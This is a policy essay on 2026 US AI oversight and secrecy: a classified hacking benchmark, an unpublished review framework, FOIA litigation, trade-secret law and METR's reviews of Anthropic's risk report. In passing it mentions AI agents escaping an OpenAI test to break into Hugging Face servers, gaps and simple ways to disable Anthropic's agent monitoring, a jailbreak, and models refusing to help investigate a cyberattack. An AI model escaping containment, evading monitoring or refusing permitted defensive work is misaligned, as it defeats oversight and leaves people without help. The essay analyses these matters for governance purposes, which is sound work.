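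The judges' request for a classification adviser is also worth copying. An AI office will make many small decisions about what it can say in public, and its staff may withhold too much if they have to guess. The adviser would need to join early enough to influence how people write the documents, because leaving secrets out is much easier than removing them afterwards.

A category like Safeguards Information could help protect material such as lists of unrepaired software weaknesses. The lawful-purpose test for controlled unclassified information may be too loose for such lists, while a full clearance may be stricter than necessary. Safeguards Information falls between the two, requiring a background check and a need to know. But Congress created that category by statute, and it would probably have to do the same for AI.

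The NRC's timetable would be too slow for AI models. Its notice describes Paducah as only the sixth enrichment licensing case, and the rulings it cites from earlier cases go back to 1992, whereas CAISI has already completed dozens of evaluations. At the pace of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, a developer could release five models during a 16-month review. Even the 100-day pause for clearances is longer than the gap between those two models. An AI office would do better to keep a group of lawyers and outside experts who already have clearances, so that developers could choose from them when a dispute arose.

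A nuclear plant also stays in one place and changes less than an AI model. NRC inspectors can return after a year and expect to find the same building, with the same company responsible for it. An AI developer can change a model every week, and a stolen copy can run in another country. Approving one version at one site would therefore provide much less assurance than approving a plant does. An AI overseer would need continuing access to new versions and to reports of problems, so the Safety Board's experience is at least as relevant as the NRC's.

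That experience suggests that an AI office should have more than a general right to information. It should be able to speak directly to the engineers who run a model or a test, without a liaison deciding how they may answer. It should also have deadlines for replies, and report late answers as well as refusals. CAISI's voluntary agreements give it less support than the Board had in 2018, because the Board had a statute that the GAO could compare with the department's order.

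The NRC can also publish most of its requirements, an advantage an AI office could share only in part. Global Laser Enrichment prepared its application according to a published NRC review plan, so outsiders could read what the company had to prove even where the proof was secret. An AI regulator could publish its rules on how developers store a model's weights, report incidents and give testers access. But it could not be as open about a limit on a model's nuclear knowledge if the wording revealed which knowledge mattered.

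## What follows when the test and the threshold are secret?

In 2026 the US government had to decide how much to publish about a limit of this kind, for hacking rather than nuclear weapons. It classified the test and the threshold. It also showed the rules for taking part in a review to selected companies but did not publish them.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration had pulled an earlier version a few weeks before, when technology leaders were already at the White House for the signing. Officials had considered a 90-day review of new models, according to Mondaq, but the final order cut this to 30 days.

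The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well AI models can hack. The process also had to produce a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, lead this work. The NSA's director makes the "determination" after consulting other officials, but it is unclear whether this means setting the threshold or deciding which models have crossed it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, reads it as the power to decide on individual models. On either reading, the head of an intelligence agency has the final say. The order does not mention CAISI, although the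 agencies must consult its parent, NIST.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so they can strengthen their defenses. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public might wait longer than a month.

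The order says it does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer who thought the NSA's director had misjudged its model could not sue under the order.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary system will miss models if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but called the NSA director's discretion a "dangerous precedent", according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The White House denied it was overseeing all new models and said doing so would chill free speech and innovation.

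### The halt to CAISI's reports

Days after the order was signed, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that publication would be paused while agencies carried out the order.

The halt may not have been complete. In August, Representative Ro Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The wording of the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' press release, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) Lack* (2026), suggests that CAISI was still publishing something about those models.

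CAISI's public reports were unclassified, so classification law did not require officials to stop publishing them. When they stopped, outsiders lost one of their few chances to read a government office's judgment of a commercial model, just as the government was giving an intelligence agency the main role in testing models' hacking abilities.

### The June interventions

On June 12, before the framework existed, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order, which five Democratic senators later described in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

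The department did not disclose its security concern at the time. According to the senators, the concern later turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, later sued over the government's secrecy. Its *Complaint* (2026) says that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and that nobody had used this export-control authority on an AI model before. After private negotiations, the department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models four days later.

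Also on June 26, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to selected partners after talks with the administration. It made the model generally available on July 9.

Critics concluded that the government was in effect licensing AI models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the system a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The legal analysis on Mondaq suggested only that participation might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk its reputation and invite scrutiny on national security grounds.

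The critics have a good case, but they are inferring it from how companies probably reacted. The export-control directive did not rest on the June 2 order, and there is no public evidence that officials have punished a company for declining a review. But after the directive, any developer deciding whether to volunteer knew that the Commerce Department could take its product off the market in an afternoon, and would probably treat the voluntary review as mandatory.

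### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not reveal its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classified the benchmark and threshold but not the framework. An unnamed White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

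The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that those present agreed to the arrangement.

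Some of the contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered only "closed-source" models, whose developers keep the weights private, and only if they had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed national security risks. The framework did not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. The framework also contained security rules for the submitted models.

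If this account is right, publishing the framework would have shown developers how a review works and what they would be agreeing to, but not whether their models were covered, because even the companies present had no clear definition of a covered model. The leak also revealed that the framework left out models with published weights, which is a large gap because nobody can withdraw those models once they are released. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering adding them.

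The secrecy could also undermine the program. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies not briefed on the framework might stay out because they knew too little about it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign governments would count as trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

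On September 9, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the president to publish the framework. They conceded in their letter that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The framework was still unpublished the next day (CBS News, 2026).

### Objections in Congress

The five senators, who included Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, accepted that the June interventions might have been justified. They objected that nobody could predict the next one. Their U.S. Senate letter put nine questions to the administration, including:

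- how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates an unacceptable risk
- how a company could respond to the evidence against its model or appeal
- what legal authority officials relied on when they asked a company to change a model, especially if they mentioned export controls at the same time.

The senators also argued that unpredictable rules would push customers toward Chinese models. That is plausible, since a hospital or bank would hesitate to depend on software that might be withdrawn without notice, but the letter's evidence is weak. The senators cited a Chinese AI company whose share price roughly doubled after the Anthropic suspension, but share prices move for many reasons. They also cited a company that had to use a Chinese model to investigate a cyberattack because American models refused to help. That refusal came from the models' own safeguards,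 and the senators could only suggest that fear of the government had made developers overcautious.

The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. No reply appears to be public.

Other members of Congress objected to particular parts of the system. In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy about the halt to CAISI's reports (Budd, 2026). Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to justify the halt, the removal of two of CAISI's leaders, and the disappearance of documents about its testing agreements. Representative Lori Trahan called federal oversight of AI "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026). She wanted Congress to take up a transparency bill she had sponsored with Jay Obernolte, a Republican.

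The administration has said little in its own defense. The Daily Signal reported that the arguments for secrecy were national security and the fact that the document was still changing.

### The lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy filed a FOIA request for the framework with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. The request, *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), also sought the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the framework. It asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the government launched in July to coordinate finding and fixing software weaknesses, and for the terms on which companies joined it.

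The request argued that the names mattered because the public could not rule out favoritism without knowing who had access and why. It cited reports that the president took a close interest in how much companies donated to his political causes, but offered no evidence that any AI company had bought better treatment.

The cyber director's office said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, the science office asked Protect Democracy to send the request another way, and the other two agencies did not answer in time. Protect Democracy sued on September 1 in the federal district court in Washington. It told the court that it wanted only the unclassified rules around the classified benchmark and the threshold, not the benchmark or threshold themselves. It also argued that ordinary delays would make the records useless, because developers released new models every few weeks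 or months and each release might go through a review that outsiders could not examine.

In mid-September it narrowed the request to the framework's text, the trusted partners' names, the legal authority, and the terms companies had received for joining GOLD EAGLE. The government replied on October 30 that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

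The government's reply included a "Vaughn index", a list describing each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. The table is based on Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Withheld record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
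| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government released nothing, but the index shows that the messages began five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules. It also supports critics who see the system as licensing, at least for early access, because officials were telling companies which customers could have a model. The government's only record on legal authority was a draft of the order from nine days before it was signed. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

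### Do the exemptions fit?

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. The letter says disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. That phrase matches none of the three levels of damage in Executive Order 13526, though it may just be loose drafting.

The bigger difficulty is that the White House official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been speaking generally or may have been wrong, or officials may have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526 lets them classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if they consider it individually and act under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official.

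If the framework was already classified on August 4, everyone who reviewed it at the White House needed a clearance. Some company staff have clearances, but the public accounts of the meeting do not mention this requirement. The messages to AI labs raise a similar problem, because officials cannot send classified information by ordinary email.

Perhaps only part of the framework is classified, such as a passage that reveals the threshold. The government would then normally have to release the rest. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado has explained that agencies must disclose the non-exempt parts of a document unless they are "inextricably intertwined" with the exempt parts. The government's letter says that it could not reasonably separate anything in the 60 pages. That is hard to believe, because the document is meant to explain a voluntary procedure to companies and presumably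 tells them how to apply.

Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold information that another statute protects. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical information about threats and defenses that companies share with the government. The Act seems a poor fit for a framework the government wrote itself.

Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information, fits the messages better. The government says it chose the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. But the exemption would not obviously cover the criteria officials used to choose among those customers.

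Exemption 5 protects privileged communications within the government, including legal advice, communications with the president, and discussions that lead up to a decision. The exemption fits the draft order well but is harder to apply to the framework, a finished document that officials had shown to companies. The government may be relying on the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents, but it would still have to explain why showing the framework to outsiders did not weaken its claim.

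Judges usually defer to agencies on national security but expect an explanation. The Justice Department's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarizes a ruling from the same district court in September 2025. The judge found that the intelligence director's office had offered "little more than boilerplate language" to justify withholding two pages, and wrote that deference "is not equivalent to acquiescence". A judge in the Protect Democracy case could ask for a fuller explanation or read the seven-page framework in private.

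Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6. Even if Protect Democracy wins, several more models might pass through review first. The government took 12 weeks to refuse the request, even with a lawsuit pressing it to respond. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that other requesters often wait longer, with simple requests to the Education Department taking an average of 171 days.

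### The case for secret questions

The lawsuit may settle what the government can legally withhold, but not what it would be wise to withhold. The two main arguments for secrecy are that disclosure would show adversaries what the government can detect and that developers would train their models to the test. Both are strong arguments for keeping the test questions secret.

Hickok, though critical of the order, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Suppose one question tests whether a model can break into a common type of router through a weakness that only the NSA knows about. Publishing the question would reveal that weakness to every attacker. Even publishing a question about a well-known weakness would help attackers learn what the testers check for and, with enough questions, infer what they leave out.

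Training a model on the test questions could distort its score in either direction. The model may score well without being good at hacking in general. But a high score brings a review and a possible delay, so the greater worry here is that a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them.

This second argument requires only that the test be unpublished, not that it be classified. Schools, for example, keep exam papers secret without giving examiners security clearances. But testers would have to run the model on the government's own machines, as the NNSA does, to keep the questions out of the company's logs.

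The government could still describe the types of task in the benchmark. It could also publish old questions after testers had stopped using them and software makers had fixed the weaknesses, so that outside experts could judge the questions' quality.

### The threshold

The case for a secret threshold is weaker than the case for a secret test. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, compares the threshold with export controls. For decades the government has published the technical limits above which its export rules apply, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip, but kept its assessment methods classified. A company could therefore look up the limit and work out its obligations. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict whether a model will need a review before they finish training it.

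The comparison is useful but imperfect. A manufacturer knows the length of an encryption key exactly because it chose it, whereas a developer cannot know how well a model hacks until it has trained and tested it. If the threshold were 60 correct answers out of 100 secret questions, publishing the number 60 would reveal very little to an adversary, but it would not help a developer, because the developer could not give its model the test.

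De Mooy proposes a public screen so that developers know when to expect a review, with the final decision still based on the classified test. The screen could use the computing power spent on training a model. A previous federal rule set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵. Computing power is easy to measure in advance, but De Mooy acknowledges that it is a poor measure of danger, because developers can make a model more capable with additional training that takes little computing power, or structure their work to stay under the limit.

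A public hacking test would measure the right thing, but models improve too quickly for it to stay useful for long. Claude Opus 4.6 had already come close to a perfect score on Cybench. Officials would have to replace the test often and set the threshold for review low enough to catch doubtful cases. Some harmless models would be reviewed unnecessarily, but that seems acceptable because a public test lets developers plan.

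Adversaries would learn little from a published screen. They might learn roughly what level of hacking ability worries the US government, but they could guess that from the models it has restricted. Some developers would try to stay just below the screen's limit, which is a reason to keep the final test secret and to let officials ask about models below that limit.

The order may not need changing. It calls the benchmarking process classified, and Axios understood this to include the threshold. But under Executive Order 13526, an official can classify a general description of the threshold only if the official can say what damage disclosing it would do.

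### Criteria and procedure

Neither argument for secrecy applies to the procedure. An attacker gains nothing from learning how long a review lasts or how a company can appeal, and a developer cannot use that information to train a model to pass the test. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said in The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but there was "no good reason to hide how the program works".

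The administration said the document was still changing, but it could have published it as a draft. Agencies regularly publish proposed rules and revise them after comments. The administration did take comments on this draft, but the first came from three of the largest AI companies, whose interests differ from those of their customers and smaller competitors.

De Mooy proposes published rules that would limit how long a review could last. When time ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Officials would choose from a fixed set of outcomes and give written reasons, leaving out only what they had to keep secret. A developer could appeal to another part of the government. These rules would have helped during the limited release of GPT-5.6, when outsiders could not tell when the review had started or what would happen if it overran.

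Automatic release would be risky if a test found a serious danger on day 29, so officials would need a quick way to extend the review. But they would have to use it openly and say which law they were relying on.

The criteria for choosing trusted partners matter most to businesses. De Mooy estimates that roughly 100 organizations have early access, with no published rules on who is eligible. An electricity company with early access to a powerful hacking model can find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before criminals get a similar tool, while a company without access has to wait. The government has a better argument for withholding the partners' names, because attackers could use the list to see which companies lacked this protection. That argument does not apply to publishing what kind of company qualifies.

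### Whether a review took place, and how it ended

Secrecy about a review is easiest to defend before the model's release. If the government announced that an unreleased model had crossed the threshold, it would tell thieves which model was worth stealing and tell competitors what the developer was about to sell. After release, most of this justification disappears, because anyone can use the model and see that it hacks well.

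When the government forces a company to withdraw a model, it cannot hide the withdrawal. Anthropic's customers learned of the June suspension when the models stopped working, but they did not know the reason for it. Officials had grounds for withholding the details of an unfixed jailbreak, since other people could have copied it. But officials could still have said that the problem was a flaw in the safeguards and not a newly discovered ability of the model. That would have helped customers decide whether to wait or switch to a competitor, because a developer can often repair a safeguard quickly.

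De Mooy proposes a minimum level of disclosure: yearly figures on the number, length and outcomes of reviews, an unclassified summary for Congress, and a prompt public notice, with a reason, whenever the government restricts a model. The yearly figures would reveal almost nothing about the test, but they would show whether reviews usually finish on time and whether officials ever object to a model. If the figures showed 40 reviews and no objections, the public might reasonably ask whether the threshold was too high or the reviews too lenient.

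Companies have shown that they can publish much more detail after a dangerous event. In July 2026, AI models escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Protect Democracy complaint notes that OpenAI published a 37-page technical report about six weeks later. On the same day, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, using about 1,300 records of what the AI agents had done. This comparison makes it hard to defend withholding even the number of reviews, although an account of a past attack is easier to publish than the results of a test that officials intend to reuse.

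Publishing results is also risky, because people may read too much into them. De Mooy suggests that companies might join the framework so they can say their models completed a government review. Customers could easily conclude that these models are safe in general, although the order's benchmark measures only hacking. Any public notice should therefore specify what the reviewers tested, and a model that passed would still need separate tests for nuclear and biological risks.

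## How are companies' own secrets protected once the government holds them?

A developer that submits an unreleased model for government review is sharing its own secrets. If it expects officials to lose or misuse them, it may refuse a voluntary test, or agree but withhold the information that would make the test useful. US law is fairly good at stopping agencies from publishing a company's secrets, but it does much less to prevent theft or to limit how the agency itself uses them.

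### What companies fear

The most valuable thing a tester could ask for is a copy of the model's weights, which a thief could use to run the model without paying to develop it. Rivals could apply the company's training methods to their own next models. A description of the training data might also help rivals, as well as authors who want to sue the company for using their work without permission. Information about what an unreleased model can do loses its value quickly, but for a few weeks a competitor could use it to change its plans, or an investor could trade on it.

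The Congressional Research Service says companies that join the federal review of models' hacking ability may face more probing questions about the models' architecture, training data and red-teaming results. It also warns that attackers could target federal systems that hold model details and data on cyber threats.

Secrets can also reach rivals without being stolen. Officials leave for jobs in industry, and agencies hire experts who advise other developers. The White House's June order directs agencies to share their assessments of models' hacking abilities with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It does not explicitly limit each developer to the assessment of its own model.

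Once an agency has a document, others can try to force the agency to hand it over. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that someone might subpoena what companies tell the government about software weaknesses. Congressional committees can also demand records, and the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) do not entitle agencies to withhold information from Congress.

Companies may also worry that the government will use a model for more than testing. The NSA breaks into foreign computers, so a model that hacks well would be useful to it. Ropes & Gray adds that foreign developers might face objections from their home governments if they submit models to an American intelligence agency.

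A developer could avoid many of these risks by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting testers send in questions. But secret questions can't go through the company's systems, so under the federal framework the model seems to move to the government instead. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in its lawsuit over the framework, summarizes press reports that the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log all access to it. The company's own employees would have restricted access during the 30-day review. Logging should help the government catch a dishonest official, but restricting employees could interfere with development, because engineers often keep working on a model until its release.

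### The business exemption in FOIA

FOIA's Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets, and commercial or financial information "obtained from a person" that is privileged or confidential. For decades, courts generally held that information companies had to submit was confidential only if releasing it was likely to cause them substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

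The Supreme Court rejected the requirement of competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much money each store received through the food stamp program. A trial judge ordered the department to release the figures because the stores had not shown that release would cause them substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court reversed and gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether the promise is essential. Three justices would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

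An AI developer already keeps its training methods private, so it can easily meet this test for them if it gets a promise of confidentiality before handing them over. It may also meet the test for embarrassing information. Suppose a developer gives CAISI an internal memo admitting that someone accidentally switched off its safety monitoring for a month. If the memo counts as commercial information and the company has kept it private, the Court's definition covers it, even if no competitor could profit from reading it.

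In 2016, Congress limited all the exemptions so that an agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. Lower courts have disagreed about how much harm an agency must show when the information belongs to a business, so an agency might still have to explain how releasing the memo would cause harm.

The words "obtained from a person" matter more for test results. In 2010, a federal appeals court considered the Federal Reserve's records of emergency loans to banks. The banks feared losing the confidence of customers and investors if they were named. The court held that Exemption 4 did not apply because the Federal Reserve had created the information by making the loans, rather than obtaining it from the banks. By the same reasoning, a score that CAISI calculates in its own test may not count as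 obtained from a person, although notes that the developer supplied for the test would. A company therefore has a weaker claim to secrecy for a bad score than for a training method.

Under a 1987 executive order, an agency that receives a request for a company's confidential information must usually tell the company and consider its objections before releasing the information. If the agency still plans to release it, the company can ask a court to block the release.

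### The criminal ban on disclosure

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and many other kinds of business information that they learn through their work, unless the law authorizes the disclosure. The maximum penalty is a fine and a year in prison, and offenders must be removed from their jobs. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 1987 that the ban covers at least as much as Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, so an agency usually must withhold information that qualifies for the exemption.

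The ban would not help a developer in several likely situations. It mainly covers government employees, so it would not normally apply to a contractor's engineer or to an electricity company with early access to a model. An official whose poorly protected server is hacked has not "disclosed" anything. Prosecutions are rare, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that companies cannot sue under the Act. The Act also does not stop an agency from using a secret internally, for example by running a model for its own purposes after the test ends.

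The Constitution may provide a remedy for some kinds of misuse. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto objected when the Environmental Protection Agency used its research data to assess other companies' pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government might owe compensation for using data it had received while the law promised confidentiality. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the law to allow this use. A developer's rights may therefore depend on what the government promised before it received the model.

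The White House's order makes government access to covered models subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These requirements cover theft, leaks and misuse, but the order does not define "appropriate", and companies can't enforce the order in court.

A developer would therefore need a signed agreement. Ropes & Gray advised developers to study the terms carefully before opting in, since the details were still negotiable in June. A good agreement would specify who may run the model and for what purpose, when the government must delete its copy, and who pays if someone steals it. A small developer that was not invited to the August meeting can't check whether the unpublished framework covers any of this.

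### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. This duty extends to information from developers of general-purpose AI models. It also binds outside experts, whom the US criminal ban on disclosure would often not cover.

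Under Article 78, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers. They must protect the data against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it. Data that an agency never requested or has already deleted can't be stolen from it, so these rules reduce the risk of theft more directly than a penalty for disclosure does. The rules may also matter more in Europe than in the United States, because the Commission can demand documents that CAISI can only request.

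Article 78 sets no penalty for officials who break it, leaving that to other EU and national laws. It also lets European authorities share confidential information with regulators in other countries under agreements that protect it adequately, so a developer has to trust foreign governments with its secrets as well.

European law provides more grounds than Exemption 4 for disclosing secrets in the public interest. Article 78 carries over exceptions from the EU's trade-secrets directive, including one for people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. Under the EU's separate rules on access to documents, an institution must release commercially sensitive information if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Requesters seldom win on that ground, but Exemption 4 has no equivalent.

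### GOLD EAGLE

Companies that don't build AI models may also have secrets to protect, because AI models now find weaknesses in other companies' software. Suppose a model finds a flaw in payment software that several banks use. The supplier has to fix the flaw, and the banks have to know about it before criminals do. But the first bank to report it might fear a lawsuit from its customers, an accusation of colluding with competitors, or a FOIA request that makes the flaw public.

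The US government launched the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse on July 14, 2026 to handle such reports. The June order had told the Treasury to set it up with other agencies and with companies that volunteered. Its job is to:

- coordinate scanning, so that organizations don't all search the same software
- check whether reported weaknesses are real
- decide which to repair first
- coordinate the distribution of patches.

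The White House (2026) said at the launch that the clearinghouse had already begun receiving and ranking weaknesses. The clearinghouse mainly coordinates the work and does not order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, a serious omission for a program that ranks unrepaired weaknesses in banks, power companies and hospitals.

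In August, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts found the government's promises overblown, though the program could help organizations decide what to repair first. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027.

### The law behind the clearinghouse

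GOLD EAGLE relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the Act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. The Act also exempts the shared information from FOIA and preserves its trade secret status. The government may use the information for cybersecurity and a few other purposes, such as preventing deaths or prosecuting certain crimes, but regulators generally can't use it to take action against the company that shared it.

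These protections are stronger than anything in the June order, but they apply only to information about cyber threats and defenses. A bank could rely on them when it reports the flaw in its payment software, but an AI developer could not use them to protect its model's weights or training methods. Ropes & Gray advises participants to check that everything they share falls within the Act. The protection from lawsuits also generally requires companies to use a Department of Homeland Security channel when they share electronically with the government. The department takes part in GOLD EAGLE, but the order gave the lead to the Treasury.

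Congress wrote the Act before today's AI models existed. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that the Act's existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires. He still wanted Congress to add newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

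The Act is also temporary. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress restored it six weeks later. It was due to lapse again on September 30, 2026, 11 weeks after the launch of GOLD EAGLE. Protect Democracy quoted a senior administration official who said that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

Congress avoided the second lapse with a stopgap funding bill that moved the expiry date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In early November, banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

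Members of both parties support a ten-year extension, and the House included one in its version of the annual defense bill. But Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, has blocked a long extension. He wants it to include a largely unrelated ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

The short extensions seem to have done limited damage so far. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in how much companies shared, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new companies from starting. That is a particular problem for GOLD EAGLE, which needs new participants. If the Act lapsed, it would still protect information that companies had already shared, including the bank's old reports, but the bank's lawyers might tell it not to send any more.

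### What METR saw in Anthropic's private report

A company can also use commercial secrecy to keep evidence from the public when no government secret is involved. In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks from its models, and the nonprofit METR read a fuller version.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, they thought its monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

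Anthropic had good reasons to withhold some details. In its public report, it acknowledged that the monitoring did not cover all of its use of AI agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. It left out the specifics to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data, since models might learn from them how to avoid monitoring. This security reason would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors, but it does not justify making the monitoring seem more effective than it is.

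Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes and did not affect their conclusions. The public therefore learned that the missing examples were unfavorable to Anthropic, but could not judge how serious they were. The reviewers also relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, which limited their evidence.

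METR had much more access for a second review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic's public report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

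The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but did not show how close that guess was to two. METR thought the words "roughly two" would have been more informative. A rival might have learned something from the indicators behind the estimate, but very little from those words. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

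### Telling a trade secret from an embarrassment

A useful way to tell real trade secrets from merely embarrassing information is to ask what someone could do with it. If a rival could copy something or an attacker could exploit it, the company has a reason to keep it secret for as long as that remains true. If disclosure would only make customers, investors or officials think less of the company, the information is not a real trade secret. The table applies this test to typical examples.

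| Information | Who could exploit it | What the company or agency could publish |
|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | Thieves and rivals | Nothing from the file itself |
| A new training method | Rivals | A general description of any safety problems it causes |
| An unrepaired way to disable monitoring | Attackers, and possibly AI models | That a serious gap exists, with details after the repair |
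| A past monitoring failure, now repaired | Usually nobody | What failed, for how long, and what harm followed |
| An estimate of how much AI speeds up research | Rivals, if it includes the underlying data | A rounded figure and the uncertainty around it |

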